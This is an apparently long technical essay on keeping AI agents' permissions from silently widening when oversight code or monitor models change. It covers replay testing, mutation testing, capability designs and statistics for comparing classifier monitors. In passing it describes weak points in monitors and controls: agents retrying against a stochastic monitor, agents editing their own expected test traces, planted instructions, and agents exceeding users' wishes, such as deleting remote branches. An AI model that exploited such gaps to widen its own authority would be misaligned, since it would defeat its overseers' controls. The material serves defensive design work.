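GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a library that compares two versions of code on live requests. GitHub was rewriting the code that controls access to repositories, teams and organizations, and didn't trust tests alone, partly because old data contains errors that no tester would think to invent. Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, records any difference, and always returns the old code's result. This is shadow testing, as in AWS's engine replacement. The sample mismatch in the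 announcement is a widening, because the new code returns "true" for whether a certain user may pull from a certain repository, while the old code returns "false".

When the old and new results differed, GitHub found that the new code was usually at fault, but sometimes the old code or the data was. A mismatch therefore makes a good golden trace once somebody has decided which answer is right. GitHub uses Scientist only on read operations, because running two versions of code that writes data could corrupt it. GitHub was still using the library eight years later, when it changed its software for merging branches (GitHub, 2023). It also compared old and new results on all open pull requests in its own main repository.

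According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), Styra and Permit.io also sell tools that replay past authorization decisions, but neither tool is designed for agents, whose effective policy also depends on the model version, prompt, tool list and approval rules.

### What 3,000 unchanged sessions show

Suppose a team replays 3,000 recorded sessions and every decision stays the same. The 95% upper bound for generated requests, about 3/n, also holds for sessions. If a share p of all sessions would show a difference, the chance that n independent sessions show none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

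(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 sessions, the bound is 0.1%, so a company that runs 100,000 similar sessions a day could still see a changed decision in up to 100 of them.

The bound holds only if the sessions are independent. If 30 users each contribute 100 nearly identical sessions, the team has closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Requests within one session are usually even more alike, so counting each one separately would be misleading.

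Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial has a certain side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

Replaying recorded sessions is a weak test for widening. Only requests that the old version refused or sent for approval can reveal it, so requests that were allowed without approval provide no evidence against widening, however many are replayed. Logs may contain few refusals and approval prompts, because agents mostly attempt what their instructions and tools suggest is possible.

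In our example, the tidied rule newly allows access to `/workshop`. The agent works on a project in `/work` and has no reason to go elsewhere, so none of the 3,000 recorded sessions touches `/workshop`, and the rule passes them all.

Liu's replay shows the same gap with real agents. It covered 3,299 calls, including 241 writes that the engine had refused. Liu tried three looser versions of the rule, which variously tolerated different date formats, different names for a city, and differences in capitalization or surrounding spaces. None changed any of the 241 refusals. But a separate, purpose-written test showed that ignoring capitalization can let a message go to a different recipient, a case the recorded refusals didn't include.

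### Planting faults to measure a suite

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults. A program makes many copies of the policy or engine, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The score is the share of mutants the suite catches. The 67 small changes that Shivakumar and colleagues made to Agenra policies were mutants.

Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied the method to 11 policies in the language XACML in 2007. They used eleven kinds of fault, such as making a rule apply to every request, reversing its decision, or changing how the policy resolves conflicts between rules. This produced 906 mutants. They then compared three sets of requests, with these averages per policy:

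| Set of requests | Number of requests | Rules reached | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 89% | 47% |
| Smallest selection found that reaches the same rules | 3.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Built from differences found by Margrave | 5.6 | 99% | 59% |

Fewer than six well-chosen requests did better than 50 random ones. But even the best set missed two in five mutants, although it reached nearly every rule. For example, a write to `/work/report.txt` reaches our rule but still gets the same answer if somebody deletes the git exception.

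The sets caught less than 11% of the mutants that changed how rules combine. Some of the missed mutants may have been equivalent mutants, whose decisions never differ from the original's, so no test could catch them. The rest are a concern because Docker's agent software and Claude Code combine rules differently from each other.

An overall score can also hide a suite's weakness against widening. Suppose the 3,000 sessions contain only writes that the original `/work` rule allowed. We can plant five faults in that rule and compare those sessions with the colleague's three paths:

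| Planted fault | Effect | 3,000 sessions | Colleague's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/` becomes `/work` | Wider | Missed | Missed |
| The exception for git disappears | Wider | Missed | Caught |
| The exception covers only `/work/.git/hooks/` | Wider | Missed | Caught |
| "and" becomes "or" | Wider | Missed | Caught |
| `/work/.git/` becomes `/work/.git` | Narrower | Caught if a session wrote `/work/.gitignore` | Missed |

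The recorded sessions miss all four widenings, and recording more sessions would not help. Three short tests catch three of them, and adding `/workshop/a` catches the fourth. A team should therefore score widening mutants separately from the others. For a policy, a solver can identify the widening mutants and remove any mutants that behave the same as the original.

Making small, deliberate changes to the engine can reveal other gaps. Chawla and Koul made 192 such changes to the guards in their six incidents, and their tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, either because that input never reached the changed code or because the guard still returned the same result. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label, but the guard still blocked the action.

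Liu removed 16 checks from an engine one at a time and ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks after each removal. After seven of the removals, no additional attack succeeded. One of these affected only the audit log, but purpose-built tests showed that each of the other six had disabled a real protection. A later check can also stop an attack, so the suite still passes after the first check is removed. In that case, the agent gains nothing until somebody removes the later check too.

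### Expected results that nobody reads

Whenever a team deliberately changes its policy, someone has to update the expected decisions that are now wrong. Web developers have the same problem with snapshot testing, in which a tool saves a program's output and reports later differences. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues studied projects that use the testing framework Jest in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). Test suites with snapshots caught about 1.3 times as many deliberately inserted bugs (mutants) as suites without them. But 28% of the 60 developers surveyed had difficulty reviewing large sets of results, and 22% complained of false alarms.

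Jest makes it easy to replace a saved result with a new one. If somebody deletes the saved result, the next run saves whatever the program produces without checking it. Thoughtworks' *Snapshot testing only* (2020) warned that relying on snapshots alone encourages developers to delete the ones that fail.

In a permission suite, this habit can record a security hole as the expected result. Suppose a developer rewords the engine's refusal messages and, in the same edit, drops the trailing slash from `/work/`. If the traces include the wording, hundreds of them fail, and a developer who accepts all the new results also accepts the write to `/workshop/a`. Storing decisions separately from messages prevents most of these false alarms. The update tool should also stop at each decision that has become more permissive and require a person to approve it. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* documents a mode that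 steps through failures one at a time, which would suit this review. Deleting a trace should require the same approval.

Traces also go out of date when tools change. Chronicle raises an error if the code requests a recorded result more or fewer times than in the original session, so the developer knows to record the session again. It doesn't detect when the same calls come in a different order. When a tool is renamed, someone should update the traces of old bugs to use the new name, because otherwise those bugs can return without any test failing.

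Coding agents now make many of these edits themselves. If the traces are in `/work/tests/`, an agent that changes the `/work` rule can also change the expected decisions recorded there, so the team should keep the traces somewhere the agent can't write.

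## Capabilities: designs in which authority can only shrink

Proofs, tests and replayed sessions are used to find changes that widen what an agent may do after a developer has written them. Developers can also design the system so that most edits can't widen it. The main tool for this is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If a program can reach files only through the capabilities it holds, a bug in its own code can't give it more capabilities.

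### Capabilities, access lists and passwords

Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in a 1966 paper on computers that run programs for many people at once. The system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. The program refers to a block by its position in the list, so it cannot request a block that isn't listed. Our `/work` rule, by contrast, takes any path as input and must then reject the bad ones.

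An access list belongs to the resource and names the users who may use it. Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although people often treat them that way because both can record the same table of permissions. One of their reasons is that a program in an access-list system needs a separate name for the resource, such as a path, and can use that name without having any right to the resource. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

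An access token for a web service resembles a capability, but it is only text, like a password. If an attacker tricks an agent into pasting a token into an email, whoever receives the email can use the token. A Unix file descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in the kernel's table of one process's open files, so emailing somebody the number doesn't give them access to the file. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

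This difference also answers Boebert's 1984 argument, in which Alice stores her write capability where Bob can read it. The attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data, which most capability systems prevent.

The word "capability" causes confusion, as Habitat Chronicles (2017) warns. Linux, for example, has flags called capabilities, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. These flags don't name a particular resource, so they are not capabilities in the sense used here.

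### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

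The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and could not indicate which one a request relied on. Miller and colleagues call such authority ambient because a program exercises it without selecting it. Ordinary Unix programs use ambient authority. When one opens a file by name, the kernel checks the name against all of the user's permissions.

Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare's rule for opening files eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

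With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents on the grounds that agents will create confused deputies very quickly. Capabilities work well for an agent's tools but less well for the agent itself, because an attacker can influence the agent through instructions in a web page without supplying any capability. If the agent holds capabilities for both a private database and a public website, those instructions may lead it to use them together. Rajani and colleagues also found that capabilities don't prevent every confused-deputy attack.

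### A bound that doesn't depend on the code

Capability systems limit authority through three rules:

1. A program can use only the capabilities it holds.
2. It can get a capability only at the start, by creating something new, or from another program that holds one and can already send it messages.
3. It can pass on a capability unchanged or derive a weaker one (attenuation), but never a stronger one.

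Suppose an agent and its tools form a group, and no capability leads into or out of it. Whatever these programs do, they can't connect themselves to anything outside, and none of their capabilities can become stronger. Their combined authority therefore never exceeds what they had at the start, except over things they create.

This argument doesn't depend on the programs' code, so it still holds after a developer rewrites one of them, and nobody has to compare the versions. It also gives an easy upper bound in a setting where the general question of whether rights can leak is undecidable.

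However, the bound applies to the group's total authority. One program can still gain authority when another passes it a capability, so an agent that reads customer records shouldn't be in the same group as one that posts on a public website. An edit can also make a program use authority it already held. If the runtime holds a capability for all of `/home` but has only let the agent write in one folder, a bad edit to the runtime can open the rest to the agent.

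### The /work rule as a directory handle

In our example, a small launcher can open the directory and give the agent the result, called a directory handle:

```
work = open_directory("/work")
start the agent with: work

a request:  write(work, "report.txt", text)
```

UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes the same arrangement for Hardy's compiler, with a launcher that opens the debugging file and passes on its descriptor. For the handle to protect anything, the agent must have no other way to open files, and the system must refuse any path that leads out of the directory. The usual mistakes then have these effects:

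| Mistake or condition | With a path test | With a confined handle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer drops the last slash of `/work/` | Agent can write to `/workshop/a` | No effect, since both spellings open the same directory |
| Engine doesn't simplify `..` | Agent can write to `/etc/passwd` | System refuses the path |
| A link in `/work` leads to Ann's `.ssh` folder | Agent can change her login keys | System refuses to follow it |
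| Developer forgets the exception for git | Agent can write hooks | Agent can write hooks |
| Developer enters the wrong directory | Agent can write there | Agent can write there |

A directory handle avoids the errors that come from interpreting a path as text. But on Linux, a program can use an ordinary directory descriptor to reach files outside the directory, by giving a path that begins with `..` or a slash. The runtime has to request a confined lookup, and an edit that drops this option would widen the agent's access.

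The git exception is hard to express with capabilities because a handle for `/work` covers everything inside, including `.git`. The launcher could instead give the agent handles for only the subfolders it needs, but then the agent could no longer write files directly in `/work`, such as `/work/report.txt`. Alternatively, a small program could hold the handle for `/work` and refuse requests for `.git`. That program would have to check names again, and could miss variants such as `.GIT`, which usually opens the same folder on a Mac.

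Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, enforces this style of access. Once a process enters "capability mode", it can't open files by their global names, only through descriptors it holds. It can remove rights from a descriptor but not add any. It can't leave the mode, and neither can the processes it starts.

WASI gives similar handles to programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format that runs inside a host program. A WASI program can reach only the directories that the host opened for it. This limit depends on the host's code being correct. In 2024, developers of the WebAssembly host Wasmtime fixed a bug in which it blocked device names such as `COM1` on Windows but not `COM¹`, written with a superscript digit.

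### Restrictions that a program can add but not remove

Linux lets an ordinary process give up access permanently. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs on each of the process's system calls. A process can install several filters, and the kernel applies the most restrictive result. The process can't remove a filter, and its child processes inherit them all. But a filter can read only the numbers passed to a system call, not the text of a path, so it can't enforce our rule.

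Landlock, which Linux has had since 2021, can restrict access by folder. Each new set of rules adds a layer, and the kernel allows an action only if every layer does. Landlock's rules can only allow folders, so, like a directory handle, it can't allow all of `/work` except `.git`.

Developers can still undo these protections by editing the code that applies them, because nothing requires the agent to install the same filters the next time it starts. Reordering the code can also weaken the protections, since files that a process opened before the restriction generally stay usable. If a developer moves the line that opens a log file above the line that turns on Landlock, the agent's process may keep access to that file.

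A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, offers similar protection across a network. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose a file service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for `/work`. An agent adds two restrictions before passing it to a subagent:

```
c0 = HMAC(K, "token 17: files in /work")
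c1 = HMAC(c0, "only files in docs/")
c2 = HMAC(c1, "expires at 15:00")
```

The subagent receives the three texts and c2. It can add another restriction by using c2 as the next key. To remove the expiry time, it would need c1, which it can't calculate from c2. The service, which has K, recomputes the chain and checks that every restriction holds.

A macaroon's cryptography stops a holder from deleting a restriction, but the service's ordinary code determines what each restriction means. If a developer changes that code to check only whether a path starts with `docs`, the subagent can also write to `docs-private/`. The service must also reject any token with a restriction it doesn't recognize, or renaming a restriction in the code would lift it from every existing token. Because a macaroon is text, anyone who copies it can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder.

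### Independent ceilings

Many systems allow an action only if two separate layers allow it. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions that the layers allow, the agent can take the actions in A₁ ∩ A₂. After an edit to the first layer, this set becomes A₁′ ∩ A₂, which may be larger than before but can't include anything outside A₂. This limits the damage from a mistake in one layer, as long as nobody changes the other.

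However, the layers have to cover the same actions. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox doesn't cover the file-editing tools. The layers also shouldn't share code, because if both use the same library to simplify paths, a bad update to it can make both allow actions they should block.

Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, limits which permissions users can grant. A user may create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, and a similar rule covers assigning roles. An agent that edits roles under its own account therefore can't write itself a more powerful one. Administrators can exempt a user from these rules by granting the special permissions `escalate` and `bind`, so an edit that grants either deserves close review.

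Even without these exemptions, the rules limit a user's permissions more tightly than they limit the user's authority. A user who may start programs in one part of a Kubernetes system can run them under any service account there, and so use permissions the user doesn't hold.

### What the seL4 theorems say

Programs on the seL4 kernel use memory, messages and other services through capabilities. Earlier work had proved that the kernel's C code meets its specification. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proved that the code also keeps programs within an access policy.

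The policy divides the system into components and lists the authority each has over the others, such as sending messages or writing to shared memory. A state of the system matches the policy if the policy lists every authority present in that state. This includes authority from sources other than capabilities. For example, a program waiting to finish sending a message has authority because the kernel doesn't recheck its capability when the send finishes.

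Let p be the policy, s the state before a program calls the kernel, and s′ the state afterwards. The theorems are:

```
Integrity:             if s matches p, every change from s to s′
                       is one that p allows the acting component to make
Authority confinement: if s matches p, then s′ matches p
```

Because s′ matches the policy again, both theorems apply to the next call, and so on for any number of calls. Integrity covers only writing, but a later proof covers confidentiality, which is about reading.

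Components can still gain authority while the system runs, but never more than the policy lists. The policy sets a fixed limit that no program covered by the theorems can raise.

They apply only when the acting component does not have full control over another component. If two components share a channel that can carry capabilities, the policy must treat each as controlling the other, which in practice means counting them as one component.

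Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks, which must never exchange data. A large, untrusted Linux system does the routing, and a small manager program replaces it with a fresh copy each time the device switches networks. The theorems limit what the Linux system can change, even though nobody has verified its millions of lines of code. The manager controls other components, so the theorems don't limit it and somebody has to verify it separately. If a team ran a coding agent on seL4, the agent would correspond to the Linux system and its launcher to the manager.

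The proof took about ten person-months and is about 10,500 lines long. It revealed no violations in the kernel, although earlier work had found a few in the specification. Those involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread, and the developers removed them.

### The first capabilities

The theorems assume that the starting state matches the policy, and they don't show that the policy is sensible. If a developer gives an agent write access to a payroll program's memory and the policy lists that access, both theorems hold even though the payroll is unprotected from the agent.

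According to the seL4 project, developers can describe the intended distribution of capabilities in a language called capDL. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the system at startup so that it provably matches the description. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, specified an early version of this program, meant to either produce the desired state or fail safely. In *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, Brecknell (2022) adds that if a system creates components while running, someone must prove that the trusted programs set up suitable policies for the components they start. An agent that starts subagents would need such a proof for its launcher.

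seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other conditions. The proofs take for granted about 1,200 lines of startup code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code. They also assume that the hardware works and that no device writes over the kernel's memory directly. These assumptions matter in practice. The project reports no integrity faults in verified code since the proof was finished, but it has found small defects in startup code and in its assumptions about hardware.

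### Rerunning the proofs after a change

seL4's *Pull Requests* sets a rule that teams could copy for oversight code. Developers may merge a change to the kernel only if they also update the proof or show that the change doesn't affect it. One automatic check tests whether the verified code is still the same after preprocessing, the step that expands a C program's abbreviations and removes its comments. If it is, the old proof still applies. Otherwise, reviewers can run the existing proofs on the new code, and if they fail, somebody has to repair them before the merge.

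According to a log of these runs (seL4, 2025), one took just over three hours on 31 July and another took 17 minutes the next day. The system keeps the results of earlier proofs (Klein, *The seL4 GitHub test suite*), which probably explains much of the difference.

Repairing a proof can take much longer than running it. Andronick (2022) reports in *The seL4 Verification Journey* that seL4 has more than a million lines of proof, which have to change with the kernel. Developers updated several files of seL4's *Access Control Proof* in May 2025 because of a refactoring. On the project's mailing list, seL4 developers called predicting how much work such repairs will take "a bit of a black art", since a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof.

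A repaired proof shows that the new kernel satisfies the theorems, but it doesn't compare the new kernel with the old one. Developers also edit the definitions that the theorems use. Sewell and colleagues distinguished seven kinds of authority, and Brecknell's account lists eleven. Somebody therefore has to read the changed definitions to check that the theorems still rule out everything they did before.

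### Delegating less to AI agents

An agent's needs vary from task to task, so a fixed set of capabilities is usually too large for the current task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarize the issues in one GitHub repository. The agent has a common type of GitHub token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The paper also describes Progent, a 2025 system that narrows an agent's policy automatically but widens it only with approval.

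In their own proposal, the agent starts each task with little authority and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. A separate ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading private data, reading untrusted text and writing in public. The session keeps a record of these properties even after the agent returns the access, because the model may still have the data in its context. Subagents share their parent's budget and record, so starting a new subagent doesn't reset either.

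The budget gives a mathematical bound. If e(t) is the borrowed authority at time t, weighted by how powerful it is, then over a period of length T:

∫ e(t) dt ≤ starting budget + refill rate × T + any extra the owner approves

An agent with a budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 units a minute and a weight of 1 for reading a repository could borrow at most 900 repository-minutes of reading in an hour. Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent following planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent gained access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out, and the ceiling blocked publication. The simulation only illustrates the design, which nobody has built yet. The bound also limits how long the agent holds access, but because a secret can leak in seconds, it does not limit how much harm the agent does.

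*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) measured how much authority such scoping could remove, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent receives a permission only if its department's role includes it and a small language model, the classifier, predicts that the task needs it. A few other rules forbid certain pairs of permissions.

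On 100 test tasks, the role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, compared with giving every agent every permission. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. If a bad edit made the classifier approve every request, the agents' permissions would widen to their role limits but no further.

These figures count every permission removed, including those the agent needed, and 23% of tasks lost at least one needed permission. Before the experiment, Noyan set a 10% limit on this rate for practical use, and no configuration met it while also being precise enough. All the tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker writes a task description to make the classifier grant too much.

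The rules on pairs added nothing measurable while the classifier worked. They also break the guarantee for layered ceilings, which holds only if what each layer allows doesn't depend on the others. One rule removes permission to make web requests from any agent that can read the database, except in one department. Another removes it from any agent that can read uploaded files. Suppose an engineering agent's role includes all three permissions and the classifier is off. If a developer removes both reading permissions from the role, neither rule applies any longer, and the agent can make web requests that it couldn't make before. Narrowing one layer has widened the result, though this may be harmless.

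### Objections to capabilities

A one-line change to the launcher, from `/work` to `/`, gives the agent the whole disk, and a capability system can't prevent it. But the system does make the change easier to find, because a reviewer can read a short list of starting capabilities instead of every place where the program opens a file. A team can also compare this list automatically with the previous version and require approval for any addition.

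Existing programs are a greater obstacle because compilers, git and most command-line tools open files by name. WASI's standard library reduces the problem by translating ordinary paths into requests on the handles the program holds, so many programs need little or no change. Others can run unmodified inside a sandbox with a few folders, as the Linux system does on seL4. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got the disadvantages of both. Capsicum largely avoids this by disabling access through global names once a process enters capability mode.

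The agent's own runtime may need more work because none of the assistants Pirch and colleagues tested separates its file checks from the code that processes input. A handle for `/work` gives little protection if the process that reads hostile text also holds a handle for the whole disk. Developers would first have to split such a runtime into separate processes.

Nobody can take a capability back from its holder, but Miller and colleagues describe Redell's 1974 method for revoking the access it gives. Instead of giving Bob her capability for a file, Alice gives him one for a small forwarding program that passes his requests on. When she switches the program off, Bob and anyone he gave his capability to lose access. Alice has to set this up in advance, and she can't recover what Bob has already read. Short leases help if she forgets to revoke access, although Parkinson and colleagues note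 that a token may keep working briefly after it is withdrawn.

The objection with the least complete answer is that a broad capability stays broad unless the program holding it narrows it, which attenuation allows but doesn't require. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Noyan concludes that a trusted program outside the agent should make the choice and issue credentials for each task.

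That program can only choose among the permissions that exist. In Noyan's experiment, the permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that remained, because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. A better classifier couldn't have separated them unless somebody first divided the database permission into smaller ones.

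## Monitors that are AI models: what can be shown when they change

A permission to delete git branches covers both the branches a user wants deleted and the ones a colleague still needs. No rule about commands can separate them, because the distinction depends on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete remote ones.

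In auto mode, fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files in the project, and a classifier judges everything else in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action, and a slower pass reconsiders the actions it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

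### Why the proofs stop here

Suppose we replace the `/work` rule with a sentence in a monitor's prompt: "The agent may write files in /work, but never in its .git folder." Later, someone updates the monitor's model. A solver could compare two versions of the original rule because each consists of two tests on a path. A language model's decision is also a calculation, but it involves billions of numbers, and a large share of them can affect any answer. No solver can search a formula that large for witnesses, and nobody can divide it into parts that match between versions, as a checker does with two programs.

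The missing slash affected only one kind of path, but a new model can change the decision on any request, including requests unrelated to the reason for the update.

Rewording a policy can also change a monitor's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four models that judge whether an agent's recorded actions comply with a written policy. They reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes caused by rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front. A developer who moved our git exception in the same way would consider it tidying. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes under these rewrites, so the problem may shrink as monitors improve.

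A monitor can also give different answers to the same request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes running the same models twice with a setting that always picks the most likely next word. At most one response in 100 was identical, probably because the hardware adds numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing. So we have to compare the probability that each version of the monitor allows a request. If a monitor blocks an action nine times in ten, and its answers are independent, an agent that tries three times gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

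### Stricter thresholds

One kind of edit does have a guarantee. Suppose the monitor gives each action x a danger score s(x) between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is at least t. The allowed set is:

A(t) = {x : s(x) < t}

If a developer lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, every action that scores below 0.6 also scores below 0.7, so A(0.6) ⊆ A(0.7). This holds however the model calculates the score. If scores vary randomly, lowering the threshold still can't make an action more likely to be allowed, because a score is never more likely to fall below 0.6 than below 0.7.

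The guarantee covers only the monitor. According to Anthropic, auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A stricter threshold can trigger this sooner, and a person then decides on actions that the classifier might have blocked. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a stricter classifier could result in more dangerous commands being run.

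The guarantee also ends when the model changes, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three models that score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, a developer can keep the old decisions by shifting the threshold equally. But all three updates also changed the ranking of the proposals more than rerunning the same version does. After an update like that, a new threshold can restore the old block rate but not the old decisions. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 trial calls on known cases to find out what kind of change an update has made.

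### Negative flips

Almost any new model will allow something its predecessor blocked, so it is more useful to ask which new decisions are mistakes. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

| | Harmful action | Legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| Newly allowed | Negative flip, and a widening | Improvement, and a widening |
| Newly blocked | Improvement | Negative flip |

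The term "negative flip" comes from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) compared two copies of a network that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Only keeping the old model brings the rate of negative flips to zero, but the paper proposes reducing it with focal distillation, which penalizes a new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on images the old model got right. In one test this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35% with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several networks cut them to 1.70% but took about 16 times as many parameters.

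Later researchers looked for methods that need less computation and for new uses. *ELODI* (2022) is an attempt to get the benefit of averaging from a single network. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) applies the idea to malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterward. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some researchers start by requiring a negative flip rate of zero, but then relax the requirement into a penalty so that they can train the model.

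Commercial language models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. Even when an update raised the average score, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

Anthropic has reported negative flips in its own monitor. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that the monitor missed, Anthropic updated it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would have caught about 60 of those 120 and missed about 18 of the other 880.

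### Six actions out of 2,000

Suppose a team runs an old and a new monitor on the same 2,000 harmful actions:

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 1,874 | 6 |
| Old version allows | 14 | 106 |

The old monitor blocks 1,880 actions and the new one 1,888, so the average has improved. The exact McNemar test asks whether this could be luck, using only the 20 actions on which the versions differ. If flips were equally likely in both directions, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would be:

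p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12

This is weak evidence that the new monitor is better on average. If the team tests ten times as many actions and finds 140 harmful ones that are newly blocked and 60 that are newly allowed, p falls far below 0.001. The new monitor is then clearly better on average, but the list of newly allowed harmful actions has grown from six to 60. McNemar's test only compares the two counts, so a team worried about widening has to read the list as well.

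Some of the six may be random variation. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. The team should therefore run both versions several times on each action. An action that the new monitor allows only occasionally still matters, because an agent can retry it.

### What a non-inferiority test can claim

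A team that wants to show only that the new monitor is not much worse can use a non-inferiority test. The team first chooses a margin, the largest drop in the block rate it would accept. The new version passes if every value in the 95% confidence interval for the change is better than that drop. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that the margin must be fixed before anyone sees the data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice.

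In our example, the block rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.04 to +0.84 points. With a margin of 0.5 points, the new monitor passes, so the team can claim with 97.5% confidence that its block rate on actions like these is less than 0.5 points below the old one's.

The team can't claim that the new monitor never allows a harmful action the old one blocked, because it allowed six. Finding none in 2,000 independent cases wouldn't prove the claim either, since the 3/n upper bound on their rate would still be 0.15%. Setting the margin to zero would only test whether the new monitor is better on average, and it could be better on average while still allowing any number of harmful actions the old one blocked. The claim would have to hold for every possible action, including those an attacker would choose and the team didn't think to test.

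### One operation under different permissions

A monitor that blocks everything would score perfectly on a test containing only harmful actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden contexts. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 contexts and agreed on 186.

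Two of the eight monitors made no mistakes on the 160 test contexts. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content rather than permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The researchers also tested three monitors on 1,215 requests from published examples for the authorization engines Cedar and OpenFGA. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, was right on 99.1% of them. Its only wrong approval let Bob, who owned a document in a folder, view the folder itself.

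The study also shows that an edit a developer would probably describe as a formatting fix can widen access. In one setup, the monitor had to give its reasons in a structured format. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, broke the format in roughly three-quarters of its answers, and the system blocked the operation each time, which made the monitor look safe. Forcing the output into a valid format made every answer usable and raised the number of lawful operations allowed from between 10 and 13 to nearly 70 out of 80. But in one of three runs, the number of forbidden operations allowed also rose, from one to six.

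Jing and colleagues then followed each lawful request across changes in the monitor's setup. In one comparison, 13 requests began to succeed and two stopped succeeding, which raised the total from 60 to 71. One of those two was a $75 refund under an active $100 delegation. McNemar's test gives p = 0.007 for this change, but it treats requests from the same scenario as independent. A test that keeps each scenario together gives p = 0.016.

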